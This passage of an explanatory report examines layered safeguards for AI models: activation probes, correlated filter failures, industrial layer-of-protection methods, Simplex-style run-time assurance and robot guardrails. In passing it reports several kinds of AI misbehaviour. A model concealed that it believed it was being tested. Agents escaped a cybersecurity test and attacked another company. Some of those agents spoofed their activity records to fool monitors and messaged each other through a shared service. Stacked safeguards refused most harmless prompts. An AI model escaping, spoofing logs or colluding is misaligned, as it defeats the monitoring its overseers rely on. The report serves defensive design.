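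A cascade again did better than Flash alone. The probe handled the clear cases and deferred about 8% of prompts to Flash, which gave a lower weighted error at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The saving is larger than the 8% figure would suggest, presumably because the deferred prompts were mostly short. The margins of error are wide, so the cascade may not be more accurate than Flash, but it is certainly much cheaper.

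Neither system is close to stopping a determined attacker. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

### The failure on long prompts

The simplest probe in the Gemini study averaged its token scores over the whole prompt. It missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts, because the harmless text outweighed the harmful part. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 4 each and 900,000 tokens of ordinary code score −2 each. The average is almost exactly −2, so the probe classifies the prompt as harmless.

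A probe can instead score a prompt by its most suspicious passage. If it averages over ten-token windows and takes the highest average, the harmful passage in this example scores 4 however much code surrounds it. But a longer prompt has more windows that could raise a false alarm. If each of 900,000 windows had an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so, 59% of harmless prompts of this length would set off the probe.

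Kramár and colleagues found both kinds of failure:

| How the probe combines its scores | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average, with learned weights | 87.9% | 0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only (one version) | 0% | 82.1% |
| Best window of ten tokens, with learned weights (the chosen probe) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
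| Weighted average, trained on long prompts as well | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations for a million tokens don't fit in the chips' memory. The chosen probe did nearly as well after training only on shorter prompts.

The simplest probe might have seemed adequate for a product whose users send only short prompts. It would have stopped working when the developer began to accept longer prompts, even if the model hadn't changed.

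### What the coupling costs

Adding a probe does not let the application bypass the filter. The application still has to go through the gateway, which checks every exchange, so the system passes the same path tests as before. However, the monitor now depends on the internals of one model.

| | Text classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs from the model | Text | Activations for every token |
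| What a new model version requires | New thresholds, perhaps retraining | A new probe and new thresholds |
| When developers can train it | At any time | Once the model is finished |
| Who can supply it | Anyone | Someone with access to the model's internals |

A new version of a model can put different information into the same activations. If the new model has a different number of activations, the old probe can't run, and engineers will notice immediately. If the number is the same, the old probe still produces a score, but the score may be meaningless. Developers should assume that every version needs its own probe, and the gateway's version check should cover probes as well as thresholds.

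Fitting a new probe is fairly easy because developers can reuse their labelled examples, running them through the new model to collect its activations. Anthropic found that about a quarter of its training examples were enough for its own probe.

Testing the new probe takes more work because the 1,736 hours of attacks on the Sonnet 4.5 system are weaker evidence about a system with a different probe. Test results for a text classifier carry over more easily to a new model, which is why Cunningham, Wei and colleagues could compare text systems that guarded different models.

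Automation may make repeated testing practical. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. The company tested an automated system against its biological weapons classifiers and compared the results with the programme's. If such a system works on every new version, a developer could repeat the tests before each release.

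The restriction on who can supply a probe is harder to remove. A bank that uses Claude through an online service can buy a text filter from another company or write its own, but it can't attach its own probe because the service doesn't return activations. The bank has to rely on a probe from the model's developer, which has a commercial interest in reporting that the model is safe. Open-weight models don't have this problem, since anyone who runs one can read its activations.

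A developer can limit the dependence by keeping a text classifier that works without the probe. In Anthropic's cascade, the second stage already reads ordinary text. If a new model's probe weren't ready, the text classifier could check all the traffic instead of 5.5% of it, or about 18 times as much. It would need its own threshold, because the normal verdict includes the probe's score. This would be expensive, but the model would still have a filter.

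A monitor can also share only part of the model's computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues copied a model's final layer and retrained the copy to classify prompts, leaving the original unchanged. The copy performed slightly better than a separate classifier that added about 25% to the computation, and by their illustrative estimate it added only about 4%. Like a probe, the copy is tied to one model.

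### A warning from computer networks

Network engineers have had a similar debate. In the early 2000s, many researchers proposed "cross-layer" designs for wireless networks, in which software at one layer used information from another to improve speed. Kawadia and Kumar (2005) accepted in *A Cautionary Perspective on Cross Layer Design* that such designs could help, but warned that a change that looks good in isolation can have unintended effects elsewhere in the system.

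One example is a radio that adapts its speed to signal quality. It sends data at 11 megabits per second to a device less than 100 metres away, and at 2 megabits per second to one about 200 to 250 metres away. A radio fixed at 11 megabits per second can't reach the distant device, so the adaptive radio seems strictly better.

The layer above the radio chooses the route through the network with the fewest hops. Adaptive radios can make long, slow hops, so the layer chooses a few of those instead of the many short, fast hops it has to use with ordinary radios. In a simulation of 18 devices in a line, this improvement to the radio layer halved the performance of the whole network, from 455 kilobits per second with ordinary radios to 226 with adaptive ones.

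Kawadia and Kumar say they looked for scenarios in which the designs would do badly, so their simulations show that such interactions can happen but not how common they are. They also say that the routing rule may be more to blame for the poor performance than the radio.

They recommend drawing a graph with an arrow from each quantity to everything it influences. Loops in this graph need special care, because two mechanisms that keep adjusting to each other can become unstable. In another of their simulations, such a loop made a network keep alternating between being connected and disconnected. Having one mechanism change much more slowly than the other helps.

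Anthropic's probe looks fairly safe by this test. The model influences the probe, which influences the gateway's decision, but the probe does not influence the model while it writes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues suggest that future systems might use classifier signals to influence the model's choice of words. Each word would then alter the model's next activations, which would alter the probe's score and then the next word. Such a system might be safer, but testing the probe and the model separately would no longer show how they behave together.

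If developers use a probe's findings to change the model, they create a slower feedback loop through training. A simple way to separate this loop from the faster one is to keep the model fixed while they train and test the probe.

Kawadia and Kumar also warn about the combined burden of many such shortcuts, each of which looks worthwhile by itself. A developer that releases four models a year has to train and test each probe four times. Ten probes for different dangers would require forty rounds of training and testing, any of which could delay a release. Each additional probe also saves less than it seems to if one text classifier could have covered several dangers.

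The probe cascade seems worthwhile for a company that makes its own model, since an eightfold saving easily covers the cost of retraining a small classifier a few times a year. It is less worthwhile for a customer who wants an independent check.

### Turning activations into text

A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect, such as whether an exchange concerns weapons. Anthropic has also developed a method that describes a model's internal activity in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how two language models are trained together. One turns a set of activations into a short description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Both models receive a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original activations.

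A good reconstruction suggests that the description contains much of the information in the activations. But the description may not be true as a human would read it, because the reward doesn't require that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still became more informative during training. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Other methods supported these findings.

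Both language models start as copies of the model they describe, so they are more tightly coupled to it than a probe is. But the output is ordinary text, so a person or a text classifier can read it without having to interpret activations.

Demand for methods that read a model's internals is growing because written reasoning may become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

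The tools are still immature. AISI's *Technical primer* (December 2026) cautions that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Anthropic already runs production monitors that build on translating activations into text, but Lindsey writes that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

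## How much do several safety layers add if they fail together?

A monitor too unreliable to be the primary line of defence can still be useful as one of several. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes this approach, defence in depth, as having multiple protections so that a system stays safe even if some fail. Each extra layer adds less if it misses the same requests as the others.

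### The arithmetic of combined misses

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests, and a request gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If their errors are correlated, the share that both miss is:

*P* = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is each filter's miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the filters miss exactly the same requests. With a correlation of 0.3, both filters miss 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, or 3.7%.

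| Correlation | Both filters miss | Improvement over one filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10-fold |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 5.3-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 2.7-fold |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 1.6-fold |
| 1 | 10.0% | None |

For two filters with different miss rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives the probability that both miss as *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)), where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses.

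Two filters' errors can be correlated even if the filters have nothing in common, because some requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 harmful requests are hard, and each filter misses 60 of those and 40 of the 900 easy ones. Each filter then misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, about 36 hard requests and 2 easy ones get past both filters. That is 3.8% of the total, almost the same as with a correlation of 0.3.

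### An attacker who looks for the overlap

The 3.7% is an average over a fixed set of requests, but an attacker can keep rewording a request until it gets past both filters. If each new wording had an independent 3.7% chance, an attacker would have an 85% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. With a 1% chance per wording, that figure would be 39%, so even independent filters are weak against repeated attempts. A skilled attacker will do better, because each refusal gives some information about what to try next.

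Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small, older open-weight model. They ran an automated search for prompts that got harmful answers, first against each safeguard separately and then against all seven together. One safeguard, a separate model that classifies prompts and answers, provided nearly all the protection. It cut the attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%, though a different kind of search raised the rate to 19%.

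The researchers therefore tested the other six safeguards without it. The best of the six let 65% of attacks through. Based on the separate tests, all six together should have let through 47%, but they let through 57%. The five extra layers gave less than half of the expected gain. Part of the gap may arise because the attacker's search sometimes fails by chance, and the estimate from the separate tests counts those failures as protection.

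The gain is also small because some layers block few attacks. On the same 800 attack prompts, four of the seven safeguards blocked at most 30.

### How chemical plants count their layers

Chemical engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. Their method, layer of protection analysis (LOPA), estimates how often a particular accident will happen by multiplying the yearly frequency of the fault that could start it by each protection layer's probability of failure.

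*The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces a worked example from a draft of the industry's safety standard. A loss of cooling water or a failure of the steam control could cause excess pressure in a reactor, which could rupture a plastic column and start a fire.

| Factor | Cooling water fails | Steam control fails |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the fault, per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
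| An ignition source is present | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The control system fails to shut off the steam | 0.1 | Not counted |
| The operator fails to respond to an alarm | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Someone is in the restricted area | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Result, per year | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |

The second result is ten times as high because the control system can't protect the plant against its own failure. The same reasoning applies to a model's refusal training, which is a protection layer when the danger comes from the user. If the model itself misbehaves, that training has already failed, so an analyst shouldn't count it as a safeguard.

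An analyst may multiply only by layers that qualify as *independent protection layers*. Frederickson's draft lists these tests:

- The layer reduces the risk at least tenfold and is available at least 90% of the time.
- Its designers built it solely to prevent or limit one hazardous event.
- It is independent of the other layers for that event.
- It can be relied on to do its job, and its design addresses both random and systematic failures.
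- Engineers can check it regularly.

Many AI filters would fail the first test. Even if Amazon's guardrails catch 88% of harmful requests, that is only about an eightfold reduction.

In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), two of the method's originators and a colleague describe how companies misapply it. Some split one safety system into two on paper, although both halves share a controller. Counting a language model as two layers because it runs with two prompts would be a similar mistake. Companies also count two operators from the same shift as separate layers, although the rules allow only one layer per work group in each scenario.

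A layer's failure rate must also include anything that could disable or bypass it. In several companies' studies, pressure relief valves failed 0.1% to 2% of the time, but workers had left a neighbouring shut-off valve closed 1% to 4% of the time, which makes the relief valve useless. Similarly, harmful requests can bypass a filter. If a filter misses 1% of the harmful requests it checks, and another 5% of all harmful requests never reach it, its real miss rate is about 6%.

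Bridges and colleagues say that analysts can't use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) when layers aren't independent, and need fault trees or event trees instead, which can represent shared causes. The Health and Safety Laboratory (HSL, 2016), part of Britain's workplace safety regulator, adds that LOPA doesn't suit complex systems. By these standards, analysts shouldn't multiply the miss rates of several language-model filters without first showing that the filters' errors are independent.

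### Why the control system and the safety system are separate

The industry's standard is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its first edition, IEC (2003), requires designers to assess whether a common cause could disable several layers, or a layer and the control system. They have to consider the layers' independence, diversity and physical separation.

If the control system doesn't meet the standard, it must be separate enough that it can't compromise the safety system. The two may still exchange information, but they may share a device whose failure would create an emergency, such as a sensor, only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. For example, if a level sensor sticks at "low", the controller will overfill the tank, and a safety system that reads the same sensor won't detect the overfill.

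A monitor that relies only on a model's written reasoning could fail at the same time as the model, because a single fault in training could make the model misbehave and also make its reasoning misleading.

The standard's second edition limits how many layers a company may claim from its control system. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) explains that a backup controller that is running and ready to take over isn't independent of the main one, because a common cause can disable both. Similarly, a second copy of a filter helps when the first is down but misses the same harmful requests.

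### Putting common causes into the sums

Engineers usually represent common causes with the *beta factor*, *β*, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with similar components. The formula for a redundant pair in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) adds a term for these shared failures to the term for independent ones. Leaving out repair times and constants, it has roughly this form:

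*P* = ((1 − *β*)*p*)² + *βp*

Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, estimated *β* from about 12,000 maintenance notifications at six oil and gas installations. Their estimates ranged from 11% to 20% across equipment types, higher than the 5% to 7% suggested in an earlier handbook.

Two shutdown valves that each fail 1% of the time would both fail one time in 10,000 if their failures were independent. With the handbook's *β* of 5%, both fail about one time in 1,700, and with the new estimate of 12%, about one time in 780. At 12%, common causes account for 94% of the pair's failures, so adding a third identical valve would achieve little.

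When *p* is small, *β* has nearly the same effect as the correlation in the formula for two filters, so AI developers can roughly compare their layers with industrial equipment.

### What AI layers share

*SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for AI guardrails, calls independence between layers "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact". Its limits on how much a stack can miss include a term for common causes of failure, and it warns that layers fail together if they share training data, base models, policy categories or infrastructure. The table gives examples.

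| What the layers share | How they could fail together |
|---|---|
| A base model from which developers tuned both the main model and its filter | Both misunderstand the same unusual wording |
| Training data | Neither has learned to recognise harmful requests in a rare language |
| The text or records they read | One misleading passage deceives both |
| An operator | One wrong setting weakens both, or one gap in the written policy leaves both blind to a danger |
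| Hardware | One outage stops both |

Even very different monitors can fail together if they rely on the same record. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, summarise investigations of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face. Some of the agents had found ways to make their activity record show one command when they had run another. About 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. A monitor that applies fixed rules and one that uses a language model would both miss the real command if they relied on that record.

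The incident also shows that designers can easily overlook a shared component. The agents were supposed to work independently in separate sessions, but they all installed software through the same service and used it to post messages to each other.

### How often language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared errors, compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on about 14,000. When two models in the first group both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random. In the second group, the figures were 60% and 33%.

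Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

These percentages measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, so a developer can't use them as the correlation in the formula for two filters. A filter usually gives only two verdicts, harmful or harmless, so two filters that are both wrong about a request always agree. The developer needs to know how often both filters are wrong, which the study's main measure leaves out. The study does suggest that models share misconceptions, which would make it more likely that two filters both miss the same harmful request.

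*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer.

A safety stack can block a request if any one filter flags it, as Bedrock does, rather than going by majority vote. The stack then catches harmful requests that only one filter detects, but it also blocks every harmless request that any filter flags by mistake.

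### Two judges, or a judge and a set of rules?

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), Yang directly measured how often safety layers miss the same actions. The test set included 560 agent actions that a safety check should block. Yang gave these actions to a rule layer, which compares an action's text with 174 fixed patterns, and to four language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
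|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule layer and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges' errors have a correlation of about 0.43, well above the *β* of 11% to 20% that worried the oil and gas researchers. Adding the rule layer to a judge helped much more than adding the other judge, even though the rule layer was less accurate than either judge.

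Yang expresses such results as an equivalent number of independent layers. If two layers each have miss rate *p* and a share *P* of cases gets past both, this number is ln *P* / ln *p*. It is 2 if the layers fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. For the two judges in the table, it is 1.3.

Yang also used a stricter count, in which passing an action to a person doesn't count as stopping it. On that count, any two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and all four were worth only 1.65. The rule layer plus one judge was worth 1.9 to 2.1. Pairing judges from different companies made little difference. Pairs that included a DeepSeek judge were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs from a single company.

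A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to the stack. An extra set of rules lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% on the strict count, but the rules and three judges together still missed exactly the same actions, because at least one judge had already caught each action that the new rules stopped.

These results probably overstate how well the rule layer works. The project that built the rules also wrote 473 of the 560 cases, and had tuned or patched the rules using some of them. On the other 87 cases, which covered cloud services and similar systems, the rule layer missed 53%. Nobody was trying to defeat the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. The pooled results show no sign of correlation between the rules and the judges, but Yang says they don't establish independence.

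The cause of the judges' shared errors is also uncertain. Differences in difficulty between cases explained 32% to 62% of their excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a larger effect on Vicuna-7B, where difficulty explained about 71% of the correlation between safeguards, excluding the one strong safeguard. The cause doesn't change the number of joint misses, but it does affect how a developer can reduce them. Retraining a filter on different data may not help if the missed requests are hard for every language model.

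### Separate parts can have the same errors

Safety layers can fail together even under strict layering, which only limits which components may use each other. Suppose a gateway calls filter A, filter A calls filter B, and filter B calls the model. This stack is strict because each part uses only the layer directly below it. But if the developer tuned both filters from the same base model on the same examples, they will still tend to miss the same requests.

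The filters could make the same mistakes even if every connection between them were removed. The theorem that Marmsoler and colleagues proved would then guarantee only that changing one filter can't alter the other's behaviour.

Software engineers encountered shared failures in *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification so that one program's bug won't affect the others. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts, Knight and Leveson found that such programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. People with similar training made similar mistakes in the same difficult places. The same happens when language models write the programs. In a study of 12 models and 224 problems, a majority vote of five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent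 errors.

Tighter coupling can even make errors less alike: Anthropic's probe and text classifier disagreed more often than two text classifiers did.

### What makes errors differ, and what it costs

Developers can try to reduce the correlation in several ways:

- **Different kinds of check.** Yang's results favour combining fixed rules with a language model. Rules are cheap to run, but someone has to write and maintain them for each area of use.
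- **Different data.** Two teams can write their own definitions of harm and collect their own examples. This roughly doubles the work and doesn't help with requests that are hard for every model.
- **Different operators.** Lu and Bengio propose a monitor that receives a copy of an agent's activity through a one-way channel and reports to an independent person or control. One team's mistake is then less likely to disable everything, but more people need access to confidential data.

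Adding safeguards also causes more false alarms. On 100 harmless prompts, Vicuna-7B refused 8% without safeguards and 39% with the worst single safeguard. For 60% of the prompts, at least one of the seven safeguards led to a refusal. If their refusals had been independent, the figure would have been 81%, so overlap between the safeguards reduced false refusals, and more diverse safeguards would have lost some of that benefit.

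The full stack was worse still. With every safeguard in place, the model refused 83% of the prompts, including 23 that it had not refused under any single safeguard. Some safeguards changed the model's instructions or the prompt, and these changes in combination caused the additional refusals. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the model answered only two with the full stack in place.

A developer can make the filters more accurate instead of more diverse. For two filters that each miss 10% with a correlation of 0.3, reducing the correlation to 0.1 lowers the joint miss rate from 3.7% to 1.9%. Halving each filter's miss rate to 5% while the correlation stays at 0.3 lowers the joint rate to 1.7%, so the two changes help about equally. However, more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. If halving the miss rates also raised the correlation to 0.5, the joint miss rate would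 be 2.6%.

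## Can the safe part be made the bottom layer?

A model at the bottom of a stack works just as well without the safeguards above it. A designer could instead make the bottom layer a simple controller that is safe by itself and put the powerful, unpredictable component above it. Removing the upper layer would then leave a system that does less but is still safe.

Control engineers have worked on such systems for decades. The best-known design is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

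### A sorting program that nobody has to trust

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with an example about sorting a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove the same of a fast, complicated one. They can still use the fast one safely:

1. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any.
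2. When the fast program finishes, the same component reads through the list once to check the order.
3. If the order is wrong, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead.

The result is correct whatever the fast program does. Engineers can replace the fast program without proving anything about its replacement, and Sha points out that even a person could do the sorting.

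The 2001 article also argued that a simple backup is a better use of money than several complex programs. A seminar summary by Foo, also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, gives the model behind this. A program's reliability is e^(−*C*/*E*), leaving out constants, where *C* is its complexity and *E* is the effort spent on it. Suppose a team has 10 units of effort:

| How the team divides its effort | Reliability |
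|---|---|
| One program of complexity 1 | 90.5% |
| Three programs of complexity 1, with a majority vote | 83.3% |
| One program of complexity 1 and a backup of complexity 0.1, with equal effort | 99.6% |

The majority vote does worse than a single program because each of the three teams gets only a third of the effort. With these formulas, voting does better only if a single program would be at least about 96% reliable. The calculation assumes that the programs fail independently and that the system always knows when to use the backup. Sha acknowledged that neither is easy in practice.

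### When to switch back

It is easy to check that a list is sorted, but there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Simplex therefore accepts any command, correct or not, that leads to a state from which the simple controller could still recover.

The complex controller normally runs the vehicle or machine and can contain parts that are hard to verify, such as neural networks. The simple controller uses well-understood methods and gives up performance for stability. A decision module monitors the state of the system and switches control to the simple controller when necessary.

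Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal controller is sophisticated and was new with that aircraft. The secondary controller comes from the Boeing 747, whose control laws had been in use for over 25 years. The 777 should fly only in conditions that the secondary controller could handle.

The decision module has to act while the system is still in the *recovery region*, the set of states from which the simple controller can bring the system back without breaking a limit on the way. Acting when the system reaches a limit is too late, just as a driver can't avoid a wall by braking right in front of it.

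Take a car heading for a wall, with a simple controller that only brakes. At speed *v*, with deceleration *a*, the car needs this distance to stop:

*d* = *v*² / 2*a*

At 20 metres per second, braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 400 / 10 = 40 metres to stop. If the decision module checks the distance to the wall every half second, the car can travel another 10 metres between checks. The module must therefore start braking if a check finds the wall 50 metres away or less.

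Even a 50-metre threshold is enough only if the complex controller holds the speed steady. If it could accelerate at 3 m/s² until the next check, the car would cover 10.4 metres, reach 21.5 m/s and need another 46.2 metres to stop, so the threshold would have to be about 57 metres. The designer can set the threshold without predicting what the complex controller will do, but has to know the worst it could do between two checks.

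The threshold also depends on how well the car can brake. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, the car needs 80 metres to stop. A module that still assumes a dry road might leave it only 40 metres, and the car would hit the wall at about 14 m/s. The simple controller would have behaved as its designers verified, but their verification didn't cover wet roads.

For many control systems, engineers can calculate a recovery region by finding the largest region within the system's limits that the simple controller will never let the system leave. Foo notes that chemical plants often lack a precise mathematical model, so engineers may have to find the region by experiment.

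Simplex still needs access control. Sha requires that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple controller or the decision module, and that the simple controller can always run in time. If the complex controller had a direct connection to the brakes, it could bypass the decision module. The path test for filters would also detect this connection.

### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this approach *run-time assurance*. Instead of proving before a flight that a complex component is safe, they limit the harm it can do during the flight. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to the field, traces the first industry standard to Simplex. The current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written mainly for unmanned aircraft. (ASTM is an organisation that publishes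 technical standards.)

The "complex function" can be anything that hasn't gone through the usual aviation checks, including machine learning. Around it, the designer builds four components to the level of rigour that a safety assessment demands:

- An input manager checks incoming data for errors and inconsistencies.
- A safety monitor evaluates the behaviour of the complex function, the aircraft or both.
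- A recovery function can keep the aircraft safe.
- A switch passes on the output of either the complex function or the recovery function, as the monitor directs.

The designer sets two limits. The outer one is the boundary of safe behaviour, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole system. The inner one triggers the switch, like the 50 metres in the braking example. The gap between them has to allow for every delay, from reading the sensors to completing the recovery. If the gap is too wide, the monitor interrupts harmless flying, so ASTM also asks for an acceptable rate of false alarms.

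The protection covers only situations in which the monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function works, so even an excellent monitor does not help where there is no safe manoeuvre. The designer has to calculate which situations meet both conditions and make sure that nobody uses the system in any others.

After certification, engineers can upgrade the complex function with few changes to the approval, because the safety case depends on the other components. AI developers would benefit greatly from this, since they replace their models several times a year and must retrain a probe each time.

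In some designs, the recovery function can be complex. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes systems in which a neural network proposes an escape route and a monitor checks it. If the network fails to find a new safe route, the aircraft follows the last one that passed the check. This works only if the monitor can predict where a route leads.

### A test on a fighter jet

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2024 test of a related system on a modified F-16. The system was given limits on altitude, acceleration and where the aircraft could fly, and the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

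The escape manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. The system kept predicting what would happen if the aircraft began this turn immediately, and measured how close the predicted path came to a limit. Instead of switching abruptly, it blended two commands:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × escape command

The weight *λ* is close to 0 when the aircraft has plenty of room and rises to 1 at the edge of the recovery region. At *λ* = 0.25, for example, the aircraft combines three quarters of the pilot's command with one quarter of the escape command.

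Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points over five flights. In one test, they set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700. The pilot tried to fly through each in turn, and the aircraft stayed between them. In other tests, the pilot repeatedly banked towards a forbidden area, and the system kept the aircraft out.

The aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and the system began to intervene rather far above the floor. Acceleration also exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, because the system used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. Under ASTM's definition, crossing a hard safety boundary by any amount is a failure. The researchers suggest adding a margin or using a better model.

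A human pilot flew these tests, so they aren't evidence about any particular AI. But the system's guarantee doesn't depend on who or what issues the commands, and a pilot trying to break the limits is a harder test than one trying to fly well.

### Subsumption: a safe layer that others can override

A safe bottom layer is not enough if the layers above can override it. Robots built on a design called *subsumption* have this weakness. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes the design, which is made of layers of behaviour. The lowest layer avoids contact with objects, the next makes the robot wander, the one after that makes it explore, and higher layers build maps and make plans.

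Brooks's group built the lowest layer first, debugged it thoroughly and never changed it again. It forms a complete working control system and keeps running with no information about the layers above it. This resembles Simplex, except that a higher layer can insert its own data into a lower one, suppressing the data that would normally flow there.

If a higher layer crashes or is too slow, it stops suppressing the lower layers' output, and their sensible behaviour returns. Subsumption therefore protects the robot when a higher layer produces nothing, but much less when that layer produces a wrong command on time. For example, a planner could suppress the avoidance layer's output and drive the robot into a person. A faulty AI model usually fails in the second way, since it keeps producing fluent output.

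| Design | Bottom layer | Which output takes effect in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Subsumption | Simple behaviour, such as avoiding objects | The higher layer's |
| Simplex | Simple verified controller | The simple controller's, once recovery is at stake |
| Filter above a model | The model | The filter's, if the request passes through it |

*On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) quotes a 1991 critique of subsumption by Hartley, who found that the low level should sometimes override the higher ones. Hartley also complained that higher layers interfere with the internals of lower ones, so a small change at the bottom can force a redesign of the whole controller. In the terms used for AI stacks, subsumption layers rely on each other's internals.

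Gat's own robot, Tooth, also had layers, but the higher ones gave the lower ones input or advice instead of replacing their results. Tooth collected foam cups reliably over many dozens of trials. There is no record that Herbert, the most advanced subsumption robot, ever fetched a drinks can without a mistake, though Gat admits that Herbert's task was much more ambitious. Giving advice is also better for safety, because the lower layer can reject it.

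### Bringing the idea to AI models

Two papers from 2026 argue for applying these ideas from robotics to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many new robots.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* proposes two gates between a robot's AI and its motors. A decision gate rejects plans that make no sense or endanger someone, and an action gate keeps the robot's movements within physical limits. Every plan and command has to pass through them. The position paper argues from examples and does not test the design.

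A safe fallback can be hard to choose. Stopping is safe for a car in front of a wall, but one of the paper's examples is a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop, leaving it holding the pan near the child. The paper proposes that the action gate instead keep the robot at least a metre from the child, compared with 0.3 metres for an ordinary object, while it slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away.

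The action gate resembles run-time assurance, since it works with distances and speeds. The decision gate has to judge meaning, probably with another foundation model. The paper acknowledges that such a gate may make the same mistakes as the model it checks, and that it may be slow, in which case the action gate would have to keep the robot moving cautiously until the decision gate finishes its check.

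Ramnauth and colleagues apply the approach to conversation. They treat a conversation as a path through possible states, and their Grounded Observer is designed to keep it within the acceptable ones. They used it in small talk, autism therapy at home and de-escalation in schools, and report that it reduced drift into undesirable kinds of interaction.

This framework has gone further than the robot proposal, because people have used it. It also suits conversational drift, because an observer has several chances to steer a tutor back as it gradually becomes too advanced. But Ramnauth and colleagues say that their framework gives no absolute formal guarantees, because the observer can't be certain what state a conversation is in and social norms are hard to turn into precise criteria. Neither paper has a calculation like the 40-metre one for decisions about meaning.

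### What the standards recommend

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published a technical report, TR 5469, on AI in safety-related equipment. Mariani (2023), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, presented its main options shortly before publication:

- **A backup.** Engineers design a safe but less capable function without AI, and the system switches to it on detecting unsafe conditions. The backup can simply be to do nothing.
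- **A supervisor.** Engineers determine which actions are safe, and a supervising function keeps the AI within them.
- **Redundancy.** If neither a backup nor safe limits are available, several AI models run side by side and the system combines or votes on their outputs.

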